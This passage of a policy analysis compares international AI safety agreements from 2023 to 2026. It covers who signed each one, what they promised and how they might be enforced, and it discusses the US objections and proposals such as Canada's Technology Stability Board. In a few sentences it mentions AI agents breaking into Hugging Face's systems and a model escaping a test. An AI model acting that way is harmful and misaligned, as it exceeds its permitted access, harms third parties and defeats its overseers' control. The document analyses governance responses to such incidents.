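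| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Not develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their own limits | Companies publish their own frameworks | None |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, and the EU, but not the US or UK | Support public-interest AI projects and study AI's effects on energy and jobs | None | None |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | G20 members, including the US, China and the EU | Aim to limit new regulation to gaps in existing law | None | None |
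| UN statement, September 2026 | 20 or 21 countries, without the US | Explore an international institution for standards and verification | None until such an institution exists | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six states, ten companies and four civil society groups | Developers let independent experts evaluate their models and build ways to shut them down | Outside evaluations and a public repository of results | None |

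None of the seven is legally binding. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU did sign a binding treaty in 2024, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. But it does not require anyone to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and its parties may exempt their national security work.

### From Hiroshima to Paris

The first two texts are the clearest to compare. The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) published the Hiroshima code on 30 October 2023. Two days later, all seven signed the Bletchley Declaration with China and 20 other countries.

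The G7 code lists eleven actions for developers, such as testing models before and after release, publishing their limitations and protecting their weights. The larger group at Bletchley mostly recorded shared concerns and agreed to cooperate, for example through the scientific network described in The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation*. No election or major incident came between the two texts, so the wider membership is a plausible reason for the weaker promises. But the purposes also differed, because the G7 was giving companies guidance, while the British hosts wanted to start a conversation that included China.

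The Hiroshima code places few demands on the governments that wrote it. Since 2025, companies have been able to describe how they follow it in voluntary reports to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but these reports are not audits.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments and companies signed separate documents. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts only 11 signatories to the governments' declaration, including the EU, most of them Western. The companies' commitments were more demanding. Each promised to set limits on severe risks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep within those limits. But the companies choose the limits and can change them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, and the Seoul commitments gave no government the power to object.

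The Paris summit of February 2025 produced the widest agreement and probably the weakest on safety. In the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), published by Canada's Prime Minister's Office, the signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but their concrete projects concerned public-interest AI, energy use and jobs.

The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the statement, for different reasons. According to CSIS, a British spokesperson complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Weakening the safety promises further would not have satisfied either government, so a single scale from weak to strict does not fully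 describe these negotiations.

### Two texts in September 2026

On 2 September 2026, ministers from the G20, a group of the largest economies, endorsed the Carolina Principles, which the United States had proposed. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that support was unanimous and included China and Russia.

In the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), members "aim to" use existing rules for each sector where appropriate, restrict new regulation to problems that existing law cannot handle, and consider what is lost by delaying a technology. They also call on each country to develop its own policies and preserve its sovereignty. The ministers met seven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, but neither the principles nor the accompanying statement mentions loss of control.

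The US had wanted to go further. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the US would press other members not to create new institutions to oversee AI. The final principles contain no such clause, although The Star describes them as discouraging new regulatory bodies. American negotiators may have dropped the demand because Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and safety.

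Less than three weeks later, another group of countries called at the UN for stronger oversight. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, counted 20 signatories, including Canada, Finland, Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey. This is probably the same call for mandatory testing that the Dutch government published, which 21 countries and the European Commission supported. The signatories want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Such an institution would go much further than what the G20 agreed, but countries could keep a promise to explore it without ever creating it.

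Canada, Germany and Turkey joined the United States in the G20 agreement, which contained no safety duties, and then joined the UN call for international verification without the United States. This is probably the best evidence among the seven texts that a reluctant partner can weaken a common standard.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November is the most detailed of the recent texts. The six states that signed it are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies that signed include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

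The promises, as described in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), differ by signatory:

- Developers will publish the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their advanced models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build ways to interrupt them.
- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.
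- Signatories will agree on a common framework for evaluations, strengthen the reporting of serious incidents, and publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in one public repository.

The leading signatories must already do much of this. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside testing and incident reports under the EU's Code, and Finland, France and the Netherlands already apply the AI Act. If two institutes tested Heron for hacking, the repository could still help a regulator elsewhere compare their methods and scores without asking for two sets of private files. But the limit to "non-sensitive" material may exclude detailed results on biological weapons and cyberattack, the tests partners would most need to agree on.

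The leaders of Japan and the United Kingdom took part in the meeting, as did the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but their governments did not sign. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as an endorser, but the list from the Canadian prime minister's office, which A Haber cites, does not. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). BetaKit reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

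Libnanews also notes that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the declaration but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. The repository may partly address his concern, because outsiders could see which developers had published nothing.

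### Washington's objections

The US government objects to international AI regulation mainly on grounds of sovereignty and growth. Karadeglija reported that on the day of the UN statement, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, had made a milder case at the G20 meeting, saying "we want more growth and innovation around the world".

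The Carolina Principles argue that governments should use the expertise of existing regulators before writing new rules, because those regulators already understand the risks in their fields. The principles also object to delay because it leaves people without a technology that could help them. In the accompanying G20 statement, ministers say that consumers will decide through free competition which AI models best meet their needs.

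This argument is reasonable for a model that reads hospital scans, where a medical regulator knows what can go wrong and people could die because of a year's delay. It is weaker for a model that escapes from a test. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was not on sale, so consumers could not have chosen a safer one instead. The victim was also a different company from the developer, and the next victim could be in another country. The sovereignty argument is therefore hard to apply, because one government's decision not to regulate can put other countries' hospitals and companies at risk.

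The US position does not rule out cooperation on American terms. The Carolina Principles allow for voluntary international cooperation, and Bessent attended the Paris meeting, which suggests that the administration wants to follow the talks even when it does not sign.

### Proposals still under negotiation

At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to protect against AI's risks. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead one, according to a CNBC report cited in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The call came at a bad time, days after Washington had in effect taken Fable 5 offline. SecurityWeek reported that the dispute had increased European distrust of American dominance in AI.

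Experts meeting in Ottawa that week preferred a coalition of middle powers. One adviser conceded that if Carney alone called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The US-led coalition appears to have remained an idea. The Paris Call meeting, which ABC Color describes as a continuation of the contacts made at Évian, ended without an American signature.

Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. Carney suggested in September that it could resemble the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. Solomon, his AI minister, said the board would evaluate models before release to check that they work as intended, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

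The FSB names the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy. It cannot order those banks to do anything, so national regulators make them hold more capital. An AI board that worked the same way might find that Heron could plan an attack on a hospital. It would then leave the European Commission to restrict the model. Britain has no regulator with that power, so the finding would have no legal effect there.

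Testing before release would go beyond what the FSB does, because the board would need access to models that companies have not yet released. Most of those companies are American, and Washington reportedly asked two of them in September to delay AISI's access to new models. A board without the United States might have little to test. If the United States joined and the board decided by consensus, as the FSB does, the United States could block the board's decisions.

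Carney seems to want a wide membership. He called on the United States, China and France to join Canada in ensuring adequate regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. Karadeglija (2026) reported on 3 December that Solomon wanted something set up very quickly, in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*.

The EU is pursuing a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU hopes Trump's losses in the November elections will make agreement easier. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity in working with the new Congress but said it would take time.

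Congress could help by passing a federal law that resembles European rules, but it cannot join a treaty by itself. The president would have to ratify the treaty after two-thirds of the Senate approved it. Democrats will control the Senate but won't hold that many seats, so a treaty would need Republican votes as well as Trump's cooperation. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft pact.

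Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to support Canada's board. In their open letter, which Uuk also describes, they ask the EU to develop its own means of checking what companies declare about training compute and test results. A global pact would need the same capacity, since partners could not otherwise tell whether a developer had reported its largest training run.

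### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the Manchester Compact, his planned G20 agreement on AI safety, to rest on four guardrails, according to 10 Downing Street:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
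4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third could become ordinary legal duties, and both resemble promises in the Paris Call. The first describes a result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee, as AISI warned in its November letter. Negotiators would have to turn it into a requirement an inspector could check, such as a tested way to shut down every running copy of a model within ten minutes.

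The compact is due at the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The Straits Times reported that Burnham has acknowledged the world cannot wait that long to act. He therefore promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026.

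AISI does not appear to have published them by early December. On 3 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still describing technical standards as something Britain would develop with India and other countries, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*.

The leaders meeting in Miami may not be receptive to safety standards. The American hosts have narrowed the agenda to deregulation, energy and technological innovation, as NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* explains, and the leaders are due to adopt the Carolina Principles there. Britain would be presenting safety standards to governments that were endorsing lighter regulation at the same meeting.

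Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law. British companies would then be less likely to face rules that their competitors avoid. But waiting weakens Britain's position, because it will have no frontier AI law if the talks fail. The G20 works by consensus, so one reluctant member could delay both the agreement and the British law that is supposed to follow it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) considers American and Chinese support necessary, and either country could ask for weaker terms in return.

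### Do more signatories mean weaker promises?

Of the six texts that governments signed, the two with the fewest governments, the Paris Call and the Hiroshima code, are also the most demanding. If strictness were unrelated to the number of governments, this would happen by chance only one time in 15. After the G20 meeting, Virkkunen told Bloomberg that it was "not easy to agree among so many different countries".

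Two smaller agreements weaken the pattern, however. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (March 2026) commits the two countries only to explore working together on frontier models with safety built into their design. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* reports that Britain and Canada agreed in October to work on compatible security standards and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Neither agreement puts a duty on developers. With both included, the two strictest of the eight texts are only among the four smallest, which would happen by chance about one time in five.

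The AI Act is a larger exception, since it binds 27 countries and carries heavy fines. But decades before anyone proposed rules for frontier AI, those countries had given the EU the power to make laws by majority vote and to enforce them through its courts. Partners in a shared project would start without such institutions.

Which governments signed may matter more than how many did. Between 2023 and 2026, the United States helped write the Hiroshima code under Biden, refused to sign in Paris under Trump, and then led the G20 to a text that fitted its own policy. The size of the groups can explain at most a small part of this change in the American position.

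France hosted both the summit that produced the vague statement of February 2025 and the meeting that produced the firmer call of November 2026. The second group of signatories was about a tenth the size of the first, and it met after AI agents had broken into real companies. Either difference could explain the firmer promises. There are too few texts to tell which did, since only seven or so were signed, and governments changed and new incidents occurred over the same period.

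The record fits a limited version of the weakest-standard prediction, which is that when an important but reluctant government takes part, the common text seldom requires more than that government will accept. But the prediction cannot explain why the Paris Call is voluntary, because the United States did not sign it and the six states that did still set no deadline or penalty. Those states may have wanted the companies' signatures more than binding terms, or they may not have been ready to bind themselves. A shared project could also end up with voluntary terms even if its most reluctant partner stayed out.
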